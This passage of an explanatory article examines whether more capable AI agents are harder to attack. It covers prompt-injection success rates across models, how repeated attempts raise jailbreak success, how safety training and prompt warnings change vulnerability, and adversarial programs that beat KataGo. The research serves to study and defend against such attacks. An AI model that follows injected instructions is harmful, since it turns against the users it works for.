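Across 18 models, the published figures give a Spearman correlation between ordinary task completion and attack success of only 0.11 when the judge scores both, but 0.56 when the automatic checks do, so more capable agents look easier to attack by the second measure. One possible reason is that weak agents often fail at the attacker's task as well as the user's. For example, the injected instructions influenced GPT-3.5 Turbo in 16.8% of runs, but the checks found a harmful result in only 7.5%. The checks may also flag some harmless actions, which more active agents take more often.

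Nguyen and colleagues report a correlation of −0.28 between MMLU-Pro scores and judge-scored attack success. Their plot covers 16 models but leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the most capable. Agents that took more steps on ordinary tasks tended to be easier to attack (correlation about 0.50), but a given model was no more vulnerable on its longer runs.

The software around a model also affects how easily it can be attacked. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in their own simple agent program and replayed them in two commercial ones, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22% succeeded again. Some of the rest would probably have failed on a second try in the original program too, since a model doesn't act the same way every time.

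### Attempts as a budget

Attacks succeed more often when the attacker gets more attempts, much as attacks on images succeed more often when they can change pixels by more gray levels. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test in which strong attacks broke Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

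If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the success rate would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ

after n attempts, or 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The actual curve flattens much earlier, which suggests that the model is easy to break in some scenarios and very hard to break in others. Two models with the same success rate on the first attempt could therefore be far apart after 100, like two image classifiers whose margins have different spreads.

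The form of the attack can also change the ranking. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, attacked leading closed models with single messages and with longer conversations, and the models ranked differently on the two tests.

### Capability or safety training?

Newer language models are usually more capable, and their developers have usually put more work into training them to refuse harmful requests and ignore injected instructions. Either change could make them harder to attack. Comparisons of image models had a similar problem, because newer networks often combined better architectures with more data.

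Several results suggest that safety training matters more than capability alone. Howe and colleagues found that size didn't reliably protect ordinary classifiers, which had no safety training. They also tested Qwen2.5 chat models, which had received safety training, on harmful requests, and the larger models were consistently harder to attack. The early Llama models show that a less capable model can be more robust if its developer trains it heavily for safety.

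Vulnerability can also change while the model stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues added a written warning about injected instructions to five models' prompts. On a set of especially effective attacks, the average success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. The effect on task completion varied, rising by 42 percentage points for one model and falling by 17 for another.

Comparing models from one developer removes some of the differences in training, though developers may still give the models in a family different safety training. The results of these comparisons still conflict. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the more capable Claude models were harder to attack. In *INFUSE*, the larger Gemma model was harder to attack than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen2.5 model was easier, and GPT-5 was about three times as vulnerable as the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

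A better test would give models of different sizes the same safety training. The experiments on adversarially trained classifiers are the closest to this, and in them the larger models learned more from each attacked example. Capability may therefore help mainly by making safety training more effective, as it did for the image architectures that learned well from both unaltered and attacked photographs.

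### Superhuman Go programs

Programs that play the board game Go let researchers test systems with much higher ordinary performance. KataGo, the strongest public Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. Robustness also seems more likely in Go, because every opponent is already trying to win.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained only to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. They won more than 97% of games, even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level. The programs lose to amateurs, but they beat KataGo by steering it into unusual positions that it misjudges. Human experts have copied the strategy to beat several other superhuman programs. A player's ordinary rating comes from games against opponents who play well in the usual way,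 so it doesn't measure this kind of weakness.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses by training new attackers against each. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the defending program examines before each move.

| Defense | Visits per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on positions from known attacks | 512 | 91% |
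| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| A transformer in place of a convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two defenses worked well against the attacks used in training. After each round of retraining, for example, the program usually beat the previous attacker in more than 95% of games. But training the new attacker that won 81% of games took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat.

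Searching further ahead helped the defending program against some attackers. The attacker with the 81% win rate won only 4% of games when the program used 4,096 visits, but another still won 42% at 65,536 visits. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the original strategy, which a novice can easily learn to defend against.
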